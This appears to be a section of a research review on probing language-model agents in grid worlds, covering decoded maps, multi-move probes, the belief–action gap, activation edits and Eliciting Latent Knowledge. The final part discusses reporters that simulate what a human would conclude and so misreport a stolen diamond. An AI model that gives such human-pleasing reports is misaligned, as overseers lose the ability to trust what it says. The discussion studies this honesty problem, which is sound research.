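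These results are above chance, but a random map is only a rough baseline because, unlike the decoded map, it doesn't resemble the true grid. A better baseline would shift the agent and the goal on the true grid by random amounts as large as the probe's errors. If those shifted maps accounted for as many of the agent's mistakes as the decoded map does, we could learn nothing about the agent's errors from the probe's.

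Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse figure, the share of moves that were optimal on the true grid but not on the decoded map. Together, the two figures show which map the agent followed when the maps differed. In 7 × 7 grids, about 8.6% of all moves were optimal only on the true grid and 1.3% only on the decoded map, so most of the decoded map's errors there came from the probe rather than the agent. In 15 × 15 grids, the shares were almost equal, at 13.1% and 12.8% respectively. If decoded errors do reflect the agent's own mistakes, they are more likely to do so in the larger grids.

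### Decoding ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations at three tokens. The probe is a four-layer transformer with ten learned vectors, one for each future step. Each vector collects information from the same three tokens. The probe outputs all ten moves together, so it cannot use earlier predictions to make later ones fit. A probe that did so might produce a sensible route that the model had never represented.

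The probe predicted the first move correctly 40.3% of the time before the model's reasoning and 53.9% after it. It predicted all of the first four moves correctly 13% of the time before reasoning and 9% after. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from longer plans towards the immediate move.

The baseline for four moves is random guessing, which succeeds 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time. This is a very weak baseline because routes often continue straight. Suppose routes start in each direction equally often and each move repeats the last one with probability 0.7. Always answering "right, right, right, right" would then succeed 0.25 × 0.7³ ≈ 8.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same labels without activations would give a more useful baseline.

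The probe could also compute a route itself instead of reading a plan from the activations. If the activations contain only that the goal is three squares to the right and two up, each of the ten vectors can apply a fixed rule, such as going right first and then up. The third vector would output "right" and the fourth "up", without either output depending on the other.

Comparing probes of different sizes would help separate these explanations. This probe is large, with about 2.9 million weights in its first layer alone, and it learned from 3,000 routes. The linear Sokoban probe had 160 weights. If a small probe predicted later moves nearly as well, the activations would probably contain the route in a simple form. If accuracy rose steadily with size, the probe would more likely be calculating the route itself.

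Before each move, the model receives a new prompt with the current grid and reasons again from the beginning. Its later moves can match an earlier readout only if it keeps reaching compatible conclusions, so even a correctly decoded route would differ from a stored plan.

### The belief–action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent's moves fit a decoded belief, given the agent's apparent preferences. Its data are 3,194 decisions from one 9 × 9 grid, in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. Separate probes predict the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Together they give a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states.

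The agent's preferences come from its own moves. Okcu and colleagues assume that the model assigns each state s a value g(s) and tends to move to states with higher values. If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from s, the probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(g(T(s, a))). They fit g, a linear function of the activations, so that these probabilities match the model's choices as well as possible. The belief–action gap for a move a is then

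R = max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))]

The gap is the expected value lost by not making the best move under the decoded belief. A second quantity measures what the agent would gain by learning the exact state before it moved:

I = E_q[max over a′ of g(T(s, a′))] − max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))]

In an example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would have been worth 3.95, so the gap between the two actions is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48. Choosing after learning the state would have been worth 5.34, so learning the state is worth 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

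A gap can appear even when the agent did not act against its own belief. In the earlier two-hallway example, the gap would be 0.9 − (−0.2) = 1.1, although the agent followed its overconfident policy exactly.

The table compares moves that the model made immediately after the prompt with moves it made after reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
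| Value of learning the state I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Random guessing among the 39 walkable squares would give the exact position 2.6% of the time. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the decoded belief but did not make that belief more precise.

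However, a less precise readout can reduce the gap by itself. Suppose moving up is worth 1 in square A and 0 in square B, moving down is worth 0 in A and 1 in B, and the agent moves down. If the probe gives A a probability of 0.9, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and learning the state is worth 0.1. If the probe gives each square 0.5, the gap is zero and learning the state is worth 0.5. The gap fell and the value of learning the state rose, as in the table, but the agent's move and preferences stayed the same.

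The value function also complicates the comparison, because Okcu and colleagues fitted it separately before and after reasoning. It predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, where random guessing would get 25%. Since g is fitted to the agent's moves, a better fit tends to reduce the gap. The values also have no fixed unit, so a change from 0.467 to 0.268 is hard to interpret. As a share of R + I, the gap fell from 69% to 46%. This measure avoids the problem of units but not the effect of a vaguer belief.

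A simpler check would replace the decoded belief with the true state, which the prompt shows, and use the same values before and after reasoning, such as the distance to the goal. If the gap still fell, the cause would be better moves rather than a blurrier readout.

### Edits to activations and to text

Both groups tested whether changing the activations changed the agent's moves. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether they copied the whole grid's tokens, only the changed squares, or the tokens that the probes read. The move always changed when they copied at every layer. In a control where the same move was optimal in both grids, copying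 left the move unchanged in all 144 cases.

Copying the whole grid's activations at every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt, so we can learn little about the decoded map from that success. The single-layer failures are as hard to interpret as the failed Sokoban edits, because the original grid remains readable at other layers.

Okcu and colleagues also edited the reasoning text, adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. They edited activations too, at up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the intended move.

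| Edit | Switched to intended move |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, eventual move's probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Added sentence, eventual move's probability 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Vector associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| All activations at these tokens replaced at one layer | 20.8% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Longer passages of reasoning also had a strong effect. When the prompt from one decision was followed by the start of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the move from the original prompt a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

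These results show that the text controls the move more reliably than the tested activation edits do. They don't test the decoded position, because the added sentence named a move rather than a fact about the grid. Also, the activations at the edited tokens were chosen because a probe could predict from them how decided the model was, which doesn't show which direction in the activations stands for "left".

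### What a probe adds when the grid is in the prompt

A short program can find the agent's position by searching the prompt for the letter A. Garg's floor and ceiling are therefore both 100%, so the probe cannot show that the model inferred anything. The probe's accuracy measures how much of the grid the model has carried over to the few tokens that the probe reads.

During reasoning, the accuracy of the map decoded by Arghal and colleagues fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of agents' squares it labelled correctly fell from 85% to 55%. The model can look back at the printed grid whenever it needs to, so the worse readout doesn't mean that it has lost track of the grid.

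Asking the model can work better than probing it. For 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked whether each neighbouring square was a wall, and the model was right every time. The probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The questions required a separate run, so the answers may reflect information the model did not use when it chose its move. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a square was blocked although it had chosen to move there.

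The model's answers also give some reason to doubt that mistaken moves come mainly from a mistaken map. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at many points and asked it for an immediate move and for six facts, including the neighbouring walls and the key. The preferred move went from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, but any of the answers changed between right and wrong in only six of those cases. The six facts don't cover the whole route, so a mistake about a more distant wall could still be responsible.

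Asking the model for an immediate move revealed information that its written reasoning had not yet stated. In 753 decisions, the written reasoning settled on a move at an identifiable point. The move the model gave when interrupted had nearly always stopped changing before then, by a median of 523 tokens. A probe would add similar information about beliefs only if its errors predicted the agent's mistakes better than the prompt and the reasoning text do.

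### Eliciting latent knowledge

Every fact in the grid worlds has a reliable label, but researchers may want to ask an agent about facts that people can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report on this problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to label. Two very different reporters can do equally well on those situations:

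- A direct translator reports what the predictor's activations represent about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

The two disagree if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft, but a person watching the video would conclude that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator would give that answer.

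A readout head learns to predict its labels, whatever their source. If y is the label a person gives and s is the true state of the diamond, the head learns P(y | h) rather than P(s | h). The two are the same in every training case that people label correctly, so those cases can't distinguish a head that predicts the label from one that predicts the true state. A stop-gradient doesn't change this.

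One proposed solution was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's activations. ARC's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which the reporter could use the activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the activations without translating them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that no training strategy can solve the problem if it is indifferent between robustly capable agents, because capability alone doesn't make an agent report its beliefs honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

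The reporter also has a modern counterpart in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The same ambiguity applies if their training labels come only from facts that people can read in the text.

In the grid-world prompts, the printed position always matches the true position, so a probe could learn either to copy the printed position from the model's encoding of the text or to read what the model takes to be true. One could distinguish these by testing the probe on prompts that print the wrong position but also give the agent a reliable record of its moves. The test would be informative only when the agent's next move showed that it had trusted the record. If the probe still gave the printed position in those cases, it would have learned to read the prompt rather than the agent's belief.
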